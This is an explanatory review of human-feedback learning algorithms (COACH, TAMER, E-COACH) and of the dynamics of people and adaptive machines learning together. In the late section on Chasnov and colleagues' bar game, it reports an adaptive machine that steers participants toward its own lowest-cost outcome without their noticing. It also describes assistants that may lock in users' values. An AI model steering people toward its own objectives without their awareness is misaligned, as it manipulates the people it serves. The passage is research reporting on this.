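The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of them trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave +1, −1 or +4. They assumed the feedback arrived six steps late, or about 0.2 seconds. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in just under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve, and a single press could reward everything the robot had just done.

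COACH learned all five behaviours that the trainer tried to teach, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it. The other two combined earlier lessons. To teach the robot to find a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed to learn the two combined ones. It also tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones.

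The researchers then built a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned what its trainer had taught. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and the robot then drove forward.

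TAMER predicts the size of the reward. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying, because of the burst, and 4 for driving forward. If staying then earns a reward of only 1, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the prediction for staying from 5 to 3.8, and driving forward now looks better. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, so tapering praise cannot have this effect. The trials are a demonstration rather than a fair comparison, because the trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked and deliberately tapered the praise.

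In a more systematic comparison, the researchers tested three algorithms in simulation: COACH with a short trace, a simplified TAMER, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. Each had to cross a grid without entering a row of penalty squares. They ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
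|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalties on bad squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with a longer trace |
| Extra praise for each correct action | Failed, going round in loops | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Exact advantage of the current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. Only COACH, with a longer trace, handled all three kinds. But a computer supplied the exact advantage in the last row, so these runs don't show how closely a person could match it.

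### What the guarantee requires

COACH is called "convergent" because its updates provably move towards a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals, on average, the advantage of the current policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve, though a quite different policy might be better. The result also requires the trainer's goal to stay the same. People's goals can change, but that is a separate problem from feedback that changes while the goal stays fixed.

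The condition is looser than it looks. Feedback may differ from the advantage by any amount that depends only on the situation and not on the action. In the two-action example, the average change in θ works out as

learning rate × p(1 − p) × (average feedback for cleaning − average feedback for waiting).

Only the gap between the two grades matters. An owner who always gives cleaning +1 and waiting 0 has the same effect on average as one who tapers from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.1 and −0.9, because the gap is always 1. COACH can therefore learn from policy-dependent feedback but doesn't need it. In this example, trainers can also be too strict overall, like the people who gave the steady dog −18.3, without doing harm, as long as they are equally strict about every action.

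The dog experiment can't confirm that people meet this condition, because it compared grades for one step across different policies. COACH needs the right difference between grades for two actions under the same policy. Ho and colleagues' experiment with single steps comes closer to testing this, with mixed results. Fifteen of the 39 people broadly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 graded the type of square, rewarding a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If grades are the same for walking towards the house and away from it, COACH would have little to learn from.

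In the vacuum example, the owner taps thumbs-up on three evenings in ten when the vacuum cleans at eight. If they give no feedback when it fails to clean, the gap in average feedback is 0.3 and COACH still moves the policy towards cleaning. But if the vacuum sometimes cleans at dawn, and the owner finds this amusing enough to tap half the time while still preferring eight, the gap becomes −0.2 and the policy shifts towards dawn. This can't happen under the advantage model, because an owner who took cleaning at eight for granted would also lower their feedback for dawn by the same amount. A person may well praise the familiar action less over time without becoming harsher about the alternative.

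The trainer also has to know how the agent behaves, which they can only infer by watching it. Docking at seven is worth a lot if the vacuum will come out and clean at eight, but very little if it will stay there all night. To grade docking correctly, the owner must predict what the vacuum will do next, and that can change with every update.

Ho and colleagues found that people can follow a learner's progress quite well in a simple setting. After each simulated day, trainers rated the dog's ability, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), gave 0.85 for the second figure, but the follow-up with 41 people gave 0.49, which supports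 the lower one. The dog could occupy only nine squares and had few moves to choose from, whereas users of a household robot or a language model see a much smaller share of what it might do.

The size of each reaction can also matter. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a paper on how people train virtual agents, concludes that if "ok" counts for 1, the choice of whether "good" should count for 3 or 17 is likely to be arbitrary, as is any other choice. Multiplying all feedback by the same number only changes COACH's learning rate. But if an action usually earns an "ok" and occasionally a strong complaint, the numbers assigned to those two reactions determine whether the agent should risk it.

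### The discount factor and E-COACH

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered two kinds of trainer feedback besides the advantage. One is the immediate reward for each action, and the other is a label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that COACH converges with both, but possibly to a poor policy, because its updates leave out the discount factor γ.

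In Shah and colleagues' example, the agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going right earns 10 immediately. Going left earns 4 and then 10 a step later, for a total of 4 + 10γ, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. At γ = 0.5 the loss is small, since left is worth 9 and right is worth 10. At γ = 0.1, left is worth only half as much as right. Shah and colleagues also say in their abstract that COACH can do badly with advantage feedback, but in the body of the paper they accept the original argument that it should converge in that case.

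Shah and colleagues' alternative, E-COACH (episodic COACH), divides training into episodes. Within an episode, it keeps every earlier action in the trace at full strength and multiplies the effect of feedback at step t by γ^t. This discounts later consequences, and states that the agent reaches late, by the right amount. They prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback. With advantage feedback, the long trace does no damage on average, because the advantages of later actions average to zero and add no net credit to earlier ones. The guarantee is again local, and the updates could also stall at a saddle point, where the value is flat but not at a peak.

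The proof for correct-or-wrong labels assumes that the labels keep coming forever, which makes the trainer's target policy worth 1 + γ + γ² + …. In the earlier docking example, success ended the session, so under these labels docking earns 1 and nothing more. Backing off earns 0 and coming forward again earns 1, so going back and forth is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 once γ passes about 0.62. E-COACH maximizes the discounted sum of its feedback, so it would then learn to go back and forth instead of docking. To prevent this, the designer has to let the task continue after success, as in Knox and Stone's experiment.

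The factor γ^t also makes E-COACH awkward for long live sessions. At γ = 0.99 and the TurtleBot's pace, feedback ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the effect of feedback at the start. Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH in short episodes on a simulated grid, with ten runs for each of three kinds of feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER did badly when the feedback was the immediate reward and had difficulty when it was the advantage.

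Shah and colleagues have no proof that Q-learning converges with advantage feedback. The policy and the feedback affect each other, so both have to converge together. The researchers suspect that carefully reducing the learning rate would achieve this, but leave the question open.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-designed features to pick out the ball and the cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to a neural network that takes only pixels as input. As in Deep TAMER, they first trained part of the network without human help, here on 10,000 images from random play.

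Deep COACH also reuses feedback. It stores each reaction with up to ten preceding steps and repeatedly samples from this store to update the policy. It weights each old action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. The update also includes a term that keeps action probabilities fairly even, so that a few reactions are enough to change the agent's preferred action.

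Two of the authors trained the agent on two tasks in a room in the video game Minecraft: walking to a gold block in the centre and patrolling the walls clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 reactions. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change, and it stopped frequently on the patrol. The original COACH, using the same pretrained image features, sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever the trainer did.

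Fatigue may not explain why the trainers in the patrol task gave less feedback over time. They reacted less as the agent improved, more when it briefly forgot the route, and almost never once it was walking correctly again. Tired trainers would have been less likely to respond to the lapse. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because the trainers were two researchers who expected feedback to depend on the policy. Most of their feedback for reaching the block was also negative, unlike that of the volunteers in Knox and Stone's studies.

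If feedback depends on the policy, stored feedback can become outdated. Praise for cleaning half the kitchen was right when the vacuum usually did nothing, but Deep COACH can reuse that praise after the vacuum has learned to clean the whole floor. The weighting limits the harm by giving little weight to feedback on actions the agent now rarely takes. However, the old praise still counts as praise, even though the same action would now earn blame.

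The agent's behaviour also misleads its trainer about its policy. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to their probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues found that this made its behaviour too erratic to judge, so they had it always take the most probable action. A vacuum with a 51% probability of cleaning would then look the same as one with a 99% probability, and the term that keeps the probabilities close together makes the first case common. An owner who grades by the advantage would give almost no praise for cleaning because the habit would look established, even though the agent had barely begun to learn it.

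These papers tested COACH and its variants with simulated trainers or with the researchers themselves. Arumugam and colleagues left a study with ordinary users for later. Bahrpeyma (2026) still uses COACH as the main example of an algorithm for policy-dependent feedback and groups it with methods that guide learning directly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies how users can tell whether their feedback has improved the policy, which it says has received less attention than how agents learn from people. Its agents switch between policies that the researchers trained in advance. This is easier to run than live learning, but it leaves out the small, continual changes that a COACH trainer would have to notice.

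## When do two learners settle, oscillate or run away?

COACH's guarantee doesn't cover a trainer whose goal changes, but the agent can sometimes change that goal by adapting to it. An owner who has had spotless floors for a month may start to mind every crumb, while one who has listened to the vacuum for an hour every night may want it turned off.

### A model with two numbers

A very small model can show what happens next. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real owners. Let x be the number of minutes the vacuum cleans each evening and t the number of minutes the owner currently wants. Each evening the owner tells the vacuum how far off it was, and the vacuum corrects part of the difference:

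new x = x + α(t − x).

Here α is the vacuum's learning rate. The owner's taste changes on the same evening, at its own rate β:

new t = t + β(a + b·x − t).

Here a is how many minutes of cleaning the owner would come to want if the vacuum never cleaned, and b measures how strongly their taste follows what they are used to. If b is 0.5, each extra minute of cleaning raises the level the owner's taste is moving towards by half a minute. If b is negative, the owner comes to want less cleaning as they get more of it.

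Nothing changes once x equals t and t equals a + b·x. Together these give x = a + b·x, so the resting point is

x = t = a/(1 − b).

With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the pair rests at 20 minutes, twice what the owner would want without exposure. With a = 80 and b = −3, it also rests at 20. The learning rates don't appear in the formula, so they can't change the resting point. They affect only whether the pair reaches it and how fast. Settling at 20 minutes doesn't mean that 20 minutes is good for the owner.

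To see whether the pair gets there, let u and v be the distances of x and t from the resting point. The two updates become

new u = (1 − α)u + αv and new v = βb·u + (1 − β)v.

Now look for a pattern of distances that every evening multiplies by the same number r. Substituting ru for the new u and rv for the new v gives

r² − (2 − α − β)r + (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβb = 0.

The pair settles from any starting point if both solutions for r have magnitude below 1. For an equation of the form r² − Tr + D = 0, this holds exactly when 1 − T + D and 1 + T + D are positive and D is below 1. When the solutions are complex numbers, x and t oscillate around the resting point.

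In this model, 1 − T + D equals αβ(1 − b), which is positive only if b is below 1. The requirement that D be below 1 becomes αβ(1 − b) < α + β, and dividing by αβ gives

1 − b < 1/α + 1/β.

The requirement on 1 + T + D then holds for all rates between 0 and 1, so the pair settles exactly when b is below 1 and 1 − b is below 1/α + 1/β. Each reciprocal is at least 1, so their sum is at least 2, and the pair settles at every learning rate in this range if b is between −1 and 1. To the owner, this case looks like an ordinary period of getting used to a new appliance.

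### Swings that grow

Suppose b is −3, so each extra minute of cleaning eventually makes the owner want three minutes less. That is a strong reaction, but someone who hates both noise and dirt might have it. If both rates are 0.9, then 1 − b is 4, which is greater than 1/α + 1/β, about 2.2, so the pair can't settle. The table starts with the vacuum cleaning for 21 minutes, one more than the owner wants.

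| Minutes of cleaning, b = −3 | Start | Evening 2 | Evening 4 | Evening 6 | Evening 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates 0.9 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 50.9 |
| Vacuum slowed to 0.2 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Owner slowed to 0.2 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 19.9 |

In the first row, the swings grow by about 56% an evening, and by the tenth evening the formula gives an impossible negative number of minutes. The owner would probably say that the vacuum overreacts. They ask for less after a long clean, and by the time the short clean comes, dirt has built up and they want more. Yet the vacuum is only doing what they asked for the evening before, as a log of requests and responses would show.

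Lowering either learner's rate to 0.2 raises 1/α + 1/β to 6.1, well above 4, and the swings then shrink by about 21% an evening. The stability condition is the same whichever learner slows down, but a designer can set only the vacuum's rate.

The result also changes little if the learners take turns instead of moving at once. If the owner reacts to the vacuum's new behaviour before it changes again, the swings at rates of 0.9 start growing when b falls below about −1.5, instead of −1.2. At b = −3 the swings grow in both cases.

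### Taste that feeds on itself

If b is above 1, each extra minute of cleaning eventually makes the owner want more than one extra minute. Suppose a is 4, b is 1.2 and both rates are 0.5. The vacuum starts at zero and the owner wants 4 minutes. After 15 evenings the vacuum cleans for about 22 minutes and the owner wants 26, and after 30 evenings it cleans for about 65 minutes. The resting point given by the formula is −20 minutes, and the pair moves further from it every evening.

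Slower learning doesn't help here, because 1 − T + D is negative whatever the rates. At rates of 0.1, the vacuum still reaches 22 minutes, but only after about 74 evenings. The owner may not notice anything wrong, because they asked for every change and the vacuum always does slightly less than they would like. Growing swings are easier to notice because the owner complains in both directions.

When b is 1, the outcome depends on a. If a is positive, what the owner wants keeps growing, but more slowly. If a is zero, the owner has no preference apart from what they are used to, and any number of minutes can be a resting point. The two meet somewhere between their starting positions, closer to that of the slower learner. If the vacuum's learning rate is 0.9 and the owner's is 0.1, they end nine tenths of the way from what the vacuum was doing to what the owner originally wanted. With the rates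 reversed, they end one tenth of the way.

### What slowing the agent costs

A slow agent avoids the growing swings, but it also slows the person's own change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values and moves it towards the user's current values. The user's values move partly towards the assistant's estimate and partly towards the values that the user's surroundings favour. For one user and one assistant, this is the vacuum model with b between 0 and 1, so the pair always settles if the surroundings stay the same.

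If the surroundings keep changing, the user lags behind them. With the simulation's default values, and leaving out the influence of other people, the assistant closes 10% of the gap to the user at each step. The user closes 10% of the gap to the assistant and 5% of the gap to the surroundings. Under these equations, the user lags 40 steps behind the surroundings, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant closes only 2% of the gap to the user at each step, the lag rises to 120 steps, and if it closes 50%, the lag falls to 24.

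Tomašev and colleagues call this effect value lock-in. In their simulations, recovery from a sudden change took much longer when the assistant's pull was strong and learning was slow. The user does eventually recover in the two-learner equations, however, so "lock-in" is too strong a term for a long delay. They recommend faster learning in periods of change, but warn that rapid adjustment may in practice cause oscillations. Their basic equations can't produce growing oscillations at ordinary learning rates, because the user never reacts against the assistant's behavior.

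Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, analysed two learners who each adjust one number in very small steps to reduce their own loss. The vacuum model has this form if the vacuum's loss is ½(x − t)² and the owner's is ½(t − a − b·x)². With small enough steps, the growing swings disappear and the pair settles whenever b is below 1. The swings therefore come from large corrections based on the previous evening's information. In some other systems, however, slowing the agent can cause instability.

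A Nash equilibrium is a point at which neither learner could do better by changing alone. Chasnov and colleagues find that when two learners each adjust a single number, a stable Nash equilibrium stays stable whatever the ratio of their learning rates. This result doesn't hold when each learner adjusts several numbers. It can also fail at a resting point that one learner would leave if the other didn't hold it there.

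Suppose an owner's worry about dirt keeps growing unless the vacuum responds. Measured from the resting point, the minutes the owner wants, t, change at β(0.5t − x), while the vacuum's minutes, x, still change at α(t − x). The pair settles only if the vacuum's rate, α, is more than half the owner's rate, β. A designer who slowed the vacuum below that to prevent swings would cause them.

### Two learners with the same goal

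The vacuum and its owner each follow their own target, but when people learn to operate a machine, both sides often try to reduce the same error. Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) present what they call the first generic theoretical formulation of this situation in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*. Their model couples two linear learning systems, a human and a machine, through a joint loss function, a single measure of error that depends on both. From this they derived a learning rule for each side and simulated the two together.

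Even with a shared goal, the learners stalled or got out of sync with some settings. An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a cursor lands 10 cm to the left of where a person aims. The person learns to aim further right, and the computer learns to shift the cursor right. If each corrects 90% of the error at once, the total correction is 18 cm and the cursor lands 8 cm too far right. If each corrects half, the error is gone in one step. If each corrects 1%, the error shrinks so slowly that they hardly seem to learn.

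Müller and colleagues also found that the pair learned quickly across a broad range of settings, as long as the machine's learning rate was neither very low nor very high. The best range for the machine's rate depended little on the human's rate, which would help designers, who can seldom measure how quickly someone learns. Similarly, in the vacuum model at b = −3, the pair settles at any vacuum rate below one third, whatever the owner's rate, although the vacuum barely adapts if its rate is close to zero.

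They then tested the prediction with people who had to control a distorted cursor while the machine adapted too. Mid-range rates of machine adaptation again gave the best performance, and also the best behavioural ratings. This is better evidence than simulation alone, since the people could learn in ways the model doesn't describe. But the review *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) describes the task as one-dimensional mouse control, which gives both the person and the machine far less to learn than a prosthetic hand does.

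Madduri and colleagues interpret the theory slightly differently, concluding that the pair will converge only if designers tune the machine's rate to the user's. The two views are compatible if the safe range is wide for most people but not for everyone. The review also cites experiments in which people struggled with interfaces that adapted rapidly. These results support an upper limit on the machine's rate more than any particular value.

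### An agent that anticipates the person's learning

An agent could also adjust in advance to the changes it predicts in the person. Merel, Fox and colleagues tested this idea in a 2013 simulation, described in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record a user's brain activity and a program called a decoder turns it into movement, for instance of a cursor. The user learns to produce clearer signals while the decoder learns to interpret them.

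The simulated user had to keep a cursor on a target moving in three dimensions. The user's brain activity was a linear function of the target's position and the cursor's last displayed position, plus noise. The decoder was a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a prediction of an object's motion with each noisy new measurement. During training the decoder received the target's true position, so it did not have to infer what the user intended.

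In the first set of simulations, the two sides took turns, and each computed its best response to the other's exact current settings. The user's objective penalised strong brain signals, because otherwise the user's best strategy would have been to strengthen the signal without limit. The error fell quickly and then levelled off, but the final settings depended on the user's starting point, and so to some extent did the final error. A pair that has settled is at a Nash equilibrium, but there may be several, and some may be better than others. Merel and colleagues note that theory guarantees a single equilibrium only when the intended position at each moment is independent of the previous one, which is not true of human movement.

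In the more realistic version, neither side knew the other's settings. Each estimated them from the signals it received, and both updated at every time step. The error still fell. The researchers then gave the decoder a new update rule:

1. Estimate how the user currently produces signals, and compute the best decoder for that user.
2. Predict how the user would adapt to this decoder.
3. Compute the best decoder for the predicted user, and use it.

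Over 20 simulations, the median error was lower with this rule than with the standard one. The rule helped most when the user was unsure how the decoder worked and readily revised their understanding of it. Such a user changes quickly, so a decoder that fits only their current behaviour is soon out of date.

Looking more than one step ahead did no better than looking one step ahead, and in some cases did worse than not looking ahead at all. One likely reason is that the decoder predicts the user only approximately, and each further step builds on the previous prediction, so errors can accumulate.

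The vacuum model has a similar trade-off, because anticipating how the owner will adapt removes the swings but relies on a good model of the owner. With the correct values of a and b, the vacuum could go straight to 20 minutes and stay there, and the owner would come to want 20 minutes too, even with b at −3 and β at 0.9. But if it chose 21 minutes by mistake, the owner would come to want 17, leaving them four minutes apart.

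A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper wrote that wild oscillation was perhaps the biggest objection to letting both sides adapt. The simulations show that it need not happen, but only for an idealised user who always computes the best response to their estimate of the decoder. Another reviewer pointed out that the method had not been tested in a practical interface. The researchers replied that their parameters were inspired by realistic biological values but not fitted to any particular experiment. The work is therefore good evidence that anticipating a learner can help in principle, but it tells us little about how much it would help a patient.

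### What linear models leave out

These models make strong assumptions. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021), they assume that the user's intention is known, that the task has a defined goal and that the two sides are independent agents. Madduri and colleagues add that such models often treat people as ideal learners who are always motivated to try. A tired owner who stops giving feedback would violate that assumption.

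De Santis simulates an alternative that needs no goal. The user makes varied body movements and becomes more likely to repeat those that have a large effect on the device. Meanwhile, the interface adapts to pass on more of the movements the user tends to make. Each has its own learning rate, and in the simulations, letting both adapt worked better than keeping the interface fixed. The drawback is that the interface learns to transmit movements efficiently without any information about what the user wants to do with them.

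A linear model also assumes that doubling the exposure doubles the effect. Tomašev and colleagues list polarisation and backfire effects among the reactions that this assumption leaves out. In the vacuum model, an owner might enjoy extra cleaning until it reaches half an hour and resent any more than that. Then b would be positive below half an hour and negative above it, and no single stability test would cover both cases.

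Tastes and machines also have limits. Suppose the owner of the swinging vacuum always wants between 0 and 60 minutes. The swings then stop growing but continue. At rates of 0.9, the vacuum ends up repeating a four-evening cycle of about 2, 39, 56 and 11 minutes. A runaway vacuum would eventually stay at its maximum, and someone who saw only the last few weeks might think the household was content with it.

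Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a system with such limits built in. A model generates several items, such as images, and users pick the one closest to their taste. The developers retrain the model on the picks, and users' taste drifts towards the model's average output. When the model trains only on picks, every item can be a resting point, where the model produces only that item and users have come to prefer it. If an item starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and users' taste, it takes over completely. The two-number vacuum model has just one resting point unless b is exactly 1, so it can't show this dependence on starting conditions.

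The remedy in this model is to mix in reference data, meaning fixed examples from outside the loop. With enough of it, the system has a single resting point and reaches it from any start. Wei and colleagues illustrated the behaviour with and without enough reference data, using an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds; cats became dominant when users initially preferred them. With 90% reference data, the ten kinds of image stayed close to equal shares under either initial preference.

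The theory covers changing tastes more fully than the runs do. In the runs, the simulated users' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so they chose mostly according to an almost fixed taste. At the sharpness of choice used in these runs, the proof guarantees a single resting point only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are worst cases, and the runs with 10% picks suggest that far less reference data can be enough. How much is needed for real people, whose tastes change at unknown speeds, remains an open question.

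## What happens in experiments where people face a machine that adapts to them?

In the vacuum model, the learning rates affect whether the vacuum and its owner reach their resting point, but not where that point is. With real people, how fast the machine adapts can also change where the pair ends up, because people discover how the machine reacts to them. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) showed this in the first of three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people.

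Participants moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on their position, h, which ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. It also depended on a second number, m, which a program controlled and the screen didn't show. The program adjusted m to reduce a cost of its own. The two costs were

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

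machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm.

The person's cost is zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, and the machine's cost is zero when both are 0. Each side controls only one number, so neither can move to its own lowest-cost point alone. The researchers chose the formulas so that different theories of how the game would end made clearly different predictions.

### Four ways the game could end

Suppose an owner decides how many toys to pick up before the vacuum runs, and the vacuum sets how long it cleans. At a Nash equilibrium, neither would gain by changing its choice while the other's stayed the same.

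In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing an action with the other's reaction in mind. For example, an owner who has noticed that the vacuum cleans for longer when the floor is clear might pick up a few more toys to get a longer clean.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for reacting to the other side. If the vacuum does not enter any room with a toy on the floor, the owner may well pick up every toy, because the vacuum's rule has made that the owner's best choice.

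The fourth outcome is called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Each side has a correct belief about how the other reacts to it and responds as well as it can given that belief.

Chasnov and colleagues calculated where each outcome lies in their game, and putting those positions into the two formulas gives the costs.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
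| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The Nash outcome is the worst of the four for the person, and the machine could do better too. People often reach such outcomes with each other. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play movement versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain by cooperating. The pairs mostly settled at Nash outcomes, whereas a person playing both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

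### A machine that reacts faster

In the first experiment, the program used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly changed m in the direction that lowered its own cost. Here that amounts to

new m = m + α(h − m),

so the machine follows the person's position at learning rate α, just as the vacuum followed its owner's requests. The program updated m 60 times a second. With α at 0.003 it needed almost four seconds to close half the gap to the person, and with α at 1 it copied them immediately. Each participant played for 40 seconds at a time, twice at each of seven rates in random order. The program sometimes swapped left and right so that nobody could memorise a good position.

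With the slowest machine, people's positions centred on the Nash outcome, and with the fastest they centred on the Stackelberg outcome with the person leading. The averages did not differ significantly from these predictions (p = 0.20 and p = 0.49), and each was far from the other prediction. People were therefore better off with the faster machine. By the formulas, their cost is 0.144 at the Nash outcome and 0.080 at the Stackelberg outcome, while the machine's cost is the same at both.

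The slowest machine had an α of 0, so it didn't adapt at all. The researchers had fixed it at −0.2, its Nash value, so this condition tested only whether people could find the best reply to a constant. The evidence that the machine's speed matters comes from the shift away from the Nash equilibrium as α rose.

The shift happened because people respond to what the bar does after they move. Suppose h and m are both −0.2 and the person moves a little to the right. If m stays fixed, the bar gets taller and the person goes back. If m follows at once, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which falls until h reaches 0.2. The person can lead the machine without knowing that it exists, as long as they try a small movement and continue if the bar shrinks.

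Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who works this way and adjusts more slowly than the machine. If people had responded only to the direct effect of their own movement, with m held constant, the machine's speed would not have changed where they ended up. The same is true in the vacuum model, where the owner never takes the vacuum's reaction into account.

What people see also affects what they can learn about the machine. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) compared a display of the person's current cost with a small heat map of the costs around it. It reports that both the display and the machine's learning rate can change the outcome.

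### A machine that models the person

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, m = L × h, within each 20-second trial and revised L after every pair of trials. It started with L = 1, which means copying the person. In the second trial of each pair the program added a small constant to m and measured how far the person's typical position moved in response. It divided that by the change in m to estimate the person's response slope, s, and then chose the best rule for someone with that slope:

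new L = (1 − 2s)/(1 − s).

When the machine copies the person, the person's best response has a slope of −0.2, so if the machine moves right by 10 units, the best response is to move left by 2. The formula then raises L to about 1.17, so the machine moves further than the person. This changes the person's best response too, and in theory the process ends with L at about 1.35.

After ten rounds, the slopes of both sides' responses no longer differed significantly from the predicted slopes. The positions had moved in the predicted direction but still differed significantly from both the Stackelberg outcome and the predicted new outcome. This is good evidence that people adjusted to each new rule, but weaker evidence that the pair reached the third equilibrium within ten rounds.

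The change helped the person, but at the predicted endpoint the machine's cost is more than twice what it was when it simply copied the person. The machine had modelled how the person responds to a change in m, but not to a change in the rule itself, so each new rule was the best reply to behaviour that the person had already changed.

### A machine that adjusts its whole rule

The third experiment dealt with this problem by not modeling the person. The machine again used m = L × h, but in the second trial of each pair it made L slightly larger. It compared its own cost in the two trials and changed L in the direction that lowered that cost.

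The rule worked because a change in L also changes the person's best position, which is

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75).

With L at 1, the best position is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. If L falls to 0.9, the best position shifts to about 0.17 and the machine's cost drops to 0.014, so the machine keeps lowering L. At L = 5/11, or about 0.45, the person's cost is roughly 0.096 + 0.397h², so moving away from the centre in either direction makes the bar taller. The person stays at 0, which puts m at 0 as well, and the machine's cost reaches its minimum.

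People's positions moved from about 0.2 almost to the machine's optimum. The remaining gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 for the person's position), though the final value of L still differed from the predicted one. These tests are weaker support than the stated 20 participants would suggest, because the t-statistics are about three times the effect sizes, which fits ten people. A test on ten people could easily miss a small gap. In further experiments, people also ended up near the machine's optimum when L started at 0, when the researchers moved the optimum, and when the costs had a different mathematical form. Together, these results make a good case that the machine was steering people.

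The participants had little chance of noticing that the machine was steering them. The bar shows the square root of the person's cost, so it is only about 10% taller at the machine's optimum than at the Stackelberg outcome. It is also shorter than at the Nash outcome, so a person can be better off with a machine that steers them for its own purposes than with one that doesn't react at all.

People's optimal responses in each trial also allowed the machine to steer them. If someone had kept the cursor at 0.2 whatever the bar did, the machine's cost would have been 0.04 × (½L² − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1, so the machine would have kept copying them. By giving up small gains within each trial, the person could have kept the better outcome for good. Chasnov and colleagues mention that people and the machine could in principle reason about each other's learning in this way without end,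 but they saw no sign of it.

The machine in this experiment needed only its own cost and a rule that passed through its optimum, and it never estimated the person's cost.

A machine can also use people's responses to its rules to help them. *An Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction* (Isa, 2025) describes a game with 80 participants in which both sides share one cost but only the person knows what it is. The machine revises its guess about where the minimum lies from people's responses to its rules. Chasnov and colleagues' game shows why those responses are informative. The person's true optimum in that game is at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. If the machine's rule passes through that point, the person will choose h = 0.1 whatever the rule's slope. If the rule passes through some other point, their choice generally changes with the slope, which shows that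 the machine's guess was wrong.

Other machines estimate the person's cost function directly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people moved their wrists with help from a robot that made this estimate as they moved. For a representative participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. A steady estimate may still be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much a machine can infer from a person's behaviour about their learning.

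### Moving a cursor with forearm muscles

In the bar game, people controlled one number. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, studied a task closer to using a prosthesis. Fourteen people wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a target along an unpredictable path. A decoder multiplied each electrode's signal by a set of weights to calculate the cursor's velocity. Each person completed 16 five-minute runs, and the weights were random at the start of every run.

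The software was meant to update the decoder every 20 seconds but did so about every 18. Each time, it calculated the weights that would have given the lowest combined tracking error and penalty for large weights on the most recent data. A slow decoder then moved a quarter of the way from its old weights to these new ones, and a fast decoder moved three quarters.

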